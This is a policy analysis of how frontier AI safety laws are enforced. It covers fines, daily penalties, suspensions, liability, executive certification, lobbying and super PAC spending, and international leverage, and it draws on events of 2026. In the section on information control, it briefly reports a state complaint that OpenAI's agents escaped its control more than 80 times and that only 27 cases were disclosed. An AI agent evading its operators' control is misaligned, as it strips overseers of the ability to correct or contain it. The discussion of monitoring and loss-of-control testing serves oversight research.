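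For small developers, the maximum fine can be too high. Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the cap is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with turnover of €10 million, that is 150% of a year's revenue. In the Act's general fines, the cap for small companies is the lower of the two amounts, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, but Article 101 has no such rule. Legislators should add one, perhaps with an exception for deliberate breaches, because a heavily funded developer may have almost no sales and would otherwise face a very low cap.

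### Daily penalties

Daily penalties work best when the company can end the breach, for example by filing a missing document. Illinois will charge $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, and New York will do the same, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. A company that didn't file for a year would owe $365,000, which is equal to three minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

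A daily penalty would have to exceed $18 million to outweigh a gain of $540 million a month. EU competition law allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which would be about $8.9 million for a company with an annual revenue run rate of $65 billion. The $20 million a day in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would be just enough. Article 101 of the EU AI Act mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount, but it doesn't expressly give the Commission power to impose one.

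A large daily penalty could lead a developer to rush a safety test, and the developer and regulator may disagree about whether the work is good enough for the penalty to end. A flat daily amount would also hurt a small company much more than a large one, so the rate should depend on revenue.

### Suspension

A suspension costs the developer money immediately and can end as soon as it fixes the fault. Anthropic has at least $265.6 billion in fixed or minimum-guaranteed computing and infrastructure commitments through June 2030, according to IBTimes UK. Spread evenly over four years, that would be about $5.5 billion a month, roughly its monthly revenue at the $65 billion annual run rate.

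Officials are reluctant to punish a developer with a suspension because it disrupts users. A large developer can fall back on an older model, but a start-up with one product may not survive a month without sales.

### Liability for harm

Anthropic's largest legal penalty so far came from a lawsuit by authors, not from a regulator. They sued in 2024 over the company's downloading of pirated books, and about a year later it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, which Financial Express lists among its 2025 costs as the Bartz settlement. That was about a third of its 2025 revenue and 1,500 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. Copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work in the worst cases, and the settlement covered nearly 500,000 works. The authors had three advantages that the state frontier laws don't offer: they could count the violations, they knew roughly what each was worth, and they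 didn't have to wait for an official to sue.

Lawsuits over safety are harder to bring. After a near miss, nobody has a loss to claim, and after an accident the victims must prove that the model caused it and that the developer was careless. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states are suing OpenAI over alleged harm from ChatGPT to children and adults. Those cases may settle some of the questions about causation and carelessness. According to CNA, senators are considering a duty of care that would require developers to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would help victims who cannot see what happened inside the company.

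Liability works least well for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has, however careless it was. Anthropic has enough cash to pay for many $1 billion accidents, but not for a pandemic that costs trillions. A much smaller accident could bankrupt a small developer. Compulsory insurance would guarantee victims some money, but it might also price small developers out of the market. That burden would be smaller if the required coverage rose with a model's tested abilities.

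### Personal duties on executives

None of the four laws fines an individual executive. By contrast, the chief executive and finance chief of an American listed company have had to certify its financial reports since the Enron scandal, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. An AI law could similarly require a named executive to certify that the developer had followed its safety framework and disclosed every reportable incident. Few people would sign a false statement to save their employer a month's time, so this requirement could deter violations even at a company worth more than a trillion dollars, which can ignore a $1 million fine.

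The threat of personal punishment for signing a false statement could make executives avoid learning about problems, or lead a company to have a junior employee it considers expendable sign instead. It could also drive good people out of safety roles. In a small company, the founder may be the only person who can sign and may have no compliance staff to check the facts. These are reasons to punish knowing or reckless falsehoods, not honest mistakes, and to require that the signatory have the authority to delay a release. The rules should also bar the company from reimbursing any personal fine.

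Illinois has made it somewhat harder for a company's leaders to remain deliberately ignorant of safety problems. Large developers there must let safety staff report dangers anonymously. They must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in them. If there were a certification rule, a prosecutor could use these reports to show what the signer knew.

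## How company size and reach affect what governments can enforce

A developer that can ignore a $1 million fine may also be able to influence whether the law sets a bigger one. The extreme case is regulatory capture, which *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines by two conditions: the policy goes against the public interest, and it results from industry influence on policymakers. This excludes failed lobbying and bad laws that legislators wrote without industry's help. Much of the evidence from 2026 shows only one of the two conditions.

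### Four views of company size

The most familiar view is that size lets developers shape the rules or resist them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a few companies racing for customers and investors' money, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf singles out Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose company he thinks is winning that race. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, catalogues 249 instances of capture mechanisms, often accompanied by the argument that regulation stifles innovation. Companies can gain this influence without corruption. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that officials who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, and those people mostly work for the companies concerned. An honest official can therefore end up seeing the risks as the industry does.

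Large developers may be easier to regulate than small ones. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that frontier training needs so many chips that only a few companies can do it, and regulators can find them. Anthropic, for example, also has computing contracts it can't cancel, audited accounts and shareholders who can sue over a false prospectus. A regulator can get to know a handful of companies well but would struggle with thousands, some of which could rent chips in another country within a month.

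Others think governments already have enough power over the companies but lack the will or the knowledge to use it. Moritz von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, writes that regulators can't match private pay, and warns against letting companies become the only judges of what regulators need to know. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, emphasises will. He cites polling in which four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, while the president opposes binding ones. The strongest evidence for this view is the shutdown of Fable 5 in June, when Anthropic's size did not protect it once officials had decided to act.

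That shutdown also supports the fourth view, that the greater danger is unchecked government power over the companies. The Cato Institute objects that the executive can punish a developer without meeting any fixed threshold. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, the former White House adviser Dean Ball argues that a licensing agency would hold too much power over such a basic technology, and that both the AI industry and its opponents would put political pressure on it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that lawyers, teachers and media companies, whose work AI threatens, might try to steer a central regulator. The Institute for Law & AI thinks improvised powers without due process are a reason to legislate quickly, so people who hold this view don't necessarily want less law.

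### What would count as evidence

Size could affect safety obligations through at least six channels, and each would leave different traces.

| Channel | What would show an effect on safety obligations |
|---|---|
| Lobbying and campaign money | A duty shrinks between drafts after a company objects, or legislators drop it after receiving or fearing campaign money |
| Control of technical information | A rule omits a danger that developers knew about and officials did not |
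| Hiring from government and research bodies | Officials treat a future employer more gently than colleagues who stay in government do |
| Government reliance on AI services | An agency waives a requirement because it cannot switch supplier |
| Economic dependence on AI investment | Officials weaken a duty and give growth, jobs or investment as the reason |
| Delaying or withholding products | A government relaxes a rule after a developer keeps a product out of its market |

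A company's spending on lobbying shows only that it thinks influence is worth the money. The best evidence that lobbying changed a policy is a series of dated drafts and a record of who spoke to whom between drafts, but governments rarely publish either.

### Seventeen interviews in 2024

Because much lobbying is private, Wei and colleagues interviewed people who had observed it. The first author held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and a few Europeans, but nobody then working for a general-purpose AI developer. Each saw a list of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most at the time. Two authors then coded the transcripts independently.

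Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10 and selective release of information in nine. Only four interviewees considered donations and gifts important. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had. Most feared rules that were too weak, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

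These numbers count mentions, so they don't measure how much any channel changed a law. Showing people a list may also have prompted some answers, and no general-purpose AI rules were being enforced at the time. But the interviews support the prediction that access and framing will matter more than donations, and the events of 2026 are mostly consistent with it.

### The signing that Trump cancelled

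President Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May 2026, but he postponed the signing hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already on their way to Washington. He told reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

Accounts differ on who persuaded Trump to pull the AI safety order. Politico reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, phoned the president that morning without warning White House staff. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that Sacks had earlier signalled he could live with the draft, but then began to worry that a voluntary review would become compulsory in practice. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called. Musk denied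 it, and Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump’s AI order?*. The best-supported account is therefore of a call from one investor with access to the president, which he could have made even if the AI companies had been much smaller.

The industry was also divided. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported the order, while other companies wanted to cut the government's early access from 90 days to 14.

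In *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, Lee (2026) concluded on 29 May that federal AI safety regulation was on "indefinite hold". Four days later, Trump signed a version of the order with a 30-day limit; the earlier version had a 90-day limit. A CNBC reporter called the signed order "scaled back, slightly weaker", according to Ehsan (2026) in *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order*. The two limits are not quite comparable, because only the 90-day period ran up to public release. Both versions were voluntary and ruled out licensing.

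This is the clearest case from 2026 of industry objections changing a federal safety measure. The change was fairly small legally, since developers could have refused the longer review too. It may matter more in practice, because testers need longer than 30 days to design a new test. The episode is also good evidence for economic dependence, since Trump gave competitiveness as his reason. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) adds that he worried about a "blocker" while AI was bringing investment and jobs.

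### When developers ask for binding rules

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". By the following autumn several large developers were asking for binding rules, and critics suspected them of trying to please investors and voters. A company's motives are harder to establish than whether the rule it supports would make it do something burdensome that it isn't already doing.

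On 8 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national requirements and dropped its opposition to four California bills, according to the newsletter AI Central. Governor Newsom signed two of them the next day. The legislature had already passed both, so OpenAI's support can have affected only his decision to sign. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. It is more important to know whether OpenAI's earlier opposition had weakened the bills, which would require comparing the company's letters with successive drafts.

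In June, OpenAI had also published a blueprint for federal rules that included severe-risk evaluations and a stronger CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the blueprint lists obligations without explaining that they must be met in sequence or stating their prerequisites. A company can safely support such obligations while nobody has the means to enforce them.

Amodei has asked for more. In June he wanted the government to require tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and for automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November he published Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for legislation with five elements. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar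 el ritmo* describe them:

- Developers would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies or authorised third parties would test models and could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- A developer would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
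- Regulators could stop the training or release of models above set levels of ability if the safeguards had not kept up.

The last two would burden Anthropic heavily. It uses its own models heavily in research, so a waiting period would slow its main business. Anthropic has adopted a trial version of that rule with a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei suggests for everyone. The shorter wait would be consistent with a fear of falling behind competitors by acting alone. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

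Anthropic had completed its share sale twelve days before the essay appeared, so the essay can't have been a pitch to buyers in that offering, although the company still cares about its share price. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presents his list as a minimum and opposes broad preemption of state laws. A company that wanted weak national rules to replace strict state ones would present its list as a maximum and support broad preemption.

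The proposal may still be too lenient. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded that Congress should ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would do so. Amodei rejects a ban or a pause. If legislators treat his list as the limit of reasonable regulation, Anthropic will have set the agenda in the way Wei and colleagues' interviewees described, whatever its motives were.

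### Campaign money and the November results

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, opposed each other on AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic.

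| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

These figures come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower total of $79 million, from a tracker that counts only House and Senate seats. The higher total, $117 million, equals about 15 hours of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, so a large developer could afford to spend far more.

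Many of the candidates backed by the AI super PAC Leading the Future had safe seats, so its 85% success rate is weak evidence of its influence. As of late October, only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The same analysis found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group alleges broke disclosure rules. If so, the published totals may not show who was trying to influence whom.

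The industry's spending was less successful in contested races. A group linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, and she lost. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then backed state AI rules that the network's donors opposed.

Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress after the group spent more than $8.1 million against him. But Public First had spent about $15 million supporting him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. The RAISE Act still takes effect in January. After the race, Brockman backed out of donating a further $25 million because so many OpenAI employees objected.

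Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He seems to be right about its effect on who gets elected to Congress. But the money may still buy meetings, and a company needs far fewer allies to stop a bill than to pass one.

### Prospects in the new Congress

A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so even if all 56 Democrats agree, they will need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and, if everyone votes, 290 representatives. The Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators and 31 to 40 Republican representatives, depending on whose count of the new House seats is right. Opponents of a strict bill can therefore stop it if Trump vetoes it and a third of either chamber supports the veto.

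Wiblin expects progress in areas that avoid this fight. He thinks whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting might attract majorities big enough to override a veto. Congress could also put money for CAISI into a spending bill that the president would find hard to veto.

From January, committees with Democratic majorities can hold hearings without Republican votes or the president's signature, and can subpoena the answers that Senator Josh Hawley could only request in his letter to OpenAI. Wiblin would have developers say under oath which models they are training and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety tests. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that some Democrats plan to use this power heavily. Such hearings are probably the most certain consequence of the election for developers.

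### Information, staff and dependence

Control of technical information has a clearer effect than campaign money. If California's complaint is correct, OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times and disclosed 27 of those cases, so a legislator who relied on its disclosures would have known of roughly a third. But the state's investigators learned the total, which suggests that legal powers and a few capable staff can overcome much of the company's information advantage.

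Employees can also make information public. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that self-policing was "no substitute for hard law". Three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them and that fear was holding back safety work there. The company said the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information.

People move between government and developers often enough that a regulator may find it hard to hire anyone without ties to the industry. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently brought up Cédric O, a senior French official known for criticising the technology industry. He later co-founded the developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from duties under the EU's AI Act. Mistral has since signed the European code, so any concession he won fell short of a full exemption. Ball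 is a weaker example. He helped draft the White House's AI Action Plan, argued against licensing while at a think tank, and has since joined OpenAI, according to the author notes in the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*. He published the argument before the move, so it is not evidence that the job changed his mind.

American agencies have almost no federal AI safety duties to waive, so it is too early to tell whether reliance on AI services weakens such duties. The Pentagon's decision to remove Anthropic's models suggests that a government's dependence on one developer doesn't protect that developer. Dependence on all the large developers together might protect them better, but no dispute has tested this.

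Dependence on investment has had mixed effects. Trump has warned voters not to "kill the Golden Goose", his term for AI and data centres, but in November local voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A president can take credit for the growth from an investment boom, while particular towns have to deal with the noise and electricity bills.

### Smaller and open-model developers

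Rules that large developers support could hurt their competitors. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that a big company may want its existing practices written into law, which would cost it little and force others to catch up. AI Central makes this argument about audits and embedded evaluators. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but about 0.015% for one that takes in $65 billion.

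Coverage thresholds exempt most small companies from frontier AI rules. For example, a start-up below SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds does not have to provide California with a safety framework. One interviewee dismissed the idea of regulatory barriers to entry altogether, given that a training run costs a billion dollars. The argument that thresholds protect small companies is largely convincing for the American state laws, but weaker for the EU AI Act, which has a compute threshold ten times lower and no revenue floor. Thresholds also do little for a company that is just crossing them.

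Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai develop open-weight models, and an evaluator placed in any of these companies could watch it train a model before publication. AI Central's claim that such developers have no central organisation in which to embed an evaluator is therefore mostly wrong. Enforcement is harder after release, because a developer can't monitor, patch or switch off copies that other people run. Any law requiring it to keep those abilities would effectively ban open weights above the threshold. That would also hurt the small companies that build products on open models, though they owe no duties themselves. Legislators should decide openly whether they want that result, rather than let it follow from a shutdown clause written for hosted models.

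### Rules across borders

A developer that dislikes a country's rules can withhold its products from that country. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold a new Llama model from the European Union because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its complaint was mainly about data protection, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models still took effect a year later. Withholding a product leaves customers to competitors, so the threat works best when every large developer makes it at once.

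Control over access to its market lets the EU impose legal duties on American companies, demand their documents and fine them. This may also protect people outside the EU, because a developer that has tested a model to meet EU rules has little reason to sell an untested version elsewhere. But the European Commission's powers are weakest before a model reaches the EU market, and a developer can train it and use it internally in California for months before then.

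Smaller countries can sometimes get companies to comply too. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, added an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and restored access within about four weeks. However, Italy was enforcing an EU-wide law, and OpenAI could expect other European regulators to follow.

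A country with neither developers nor chips, and no such bloc behind it, has to ask for things that are easy for the developer to provide, and can't realistically demand access to unreleased models. The Carnegie report expects many governments to want assurance that models have passed safety tests, and to want to be told when a model causes serious harm within their borders. Such a country could require a copy of whatever the developer already files in Brussels or Sacramento, plus a named contact who must answer within a day. In the Medicare case, a rule like that would at least have settled whom OpenAI had to tell and how soon. The country could also include the same terms in its government's own purchases.

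Joint action helps if the countries agree on a single rule. Suppose each of eight countries brings a developer $10 million in profit a year, and complying with one country's rule costs $15 million. The developer would rather leave any one of them than comply. If all eight accept the same filing, which costs $20 million, the developer stays to keep its $80 million in profit. If they write eight different rules, compliance costs $120 million and the developer leaves them all. Countries could also share testers, which matters more to those that have none.

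A bloc of buyers would still depend on the US government. The bloc could not have restored Fable 5 in June, and the US government might treat the bloc's common rule as a trade barrier.

### Where the four views part

Karpf could agree with Sastry and colleagues on almost every fact above but would disagree about when size matters. Developers are easy to supervise once a law exists because they are few and visible, but they have the most influence while legislators are writing it. Von Knebel would expect better-paid, better-informed regulators to reduce that influence, whereas Birhane and colleagues blame governments' own complicity, which higher salaries wouldn't fix. Cato disagrees with the other three about whether it would be worse for a government to be too weak to stop a dangerous model or strong enough to punish a company for its opinions.

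Several things due in 2027 should help to separate the views:

| View | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Size lets developers shape or resist rules | Duties on the largest developers shrink between drafts of the federal bill after private meetings | Congress passes duties that the largest developers openly opposed |
| Size makes developers easier to regulate | New York and California find and correct breaches at large developers within months, while smaller ones escape notice | Large developers delay every case for years |
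| The limit is political will and expertise | CAISSI gets more money and staff, and then finds dangers that companies had not disclosed | A well-funded CAISSI still accepts the companies' own accounts |
| Unchecked government power is the greater danger | Officials again restrict a model without giving reasons, and the target is a company that had criticised them | Congress requires written reasons and an appeal, and officials treat critics and donors alike |
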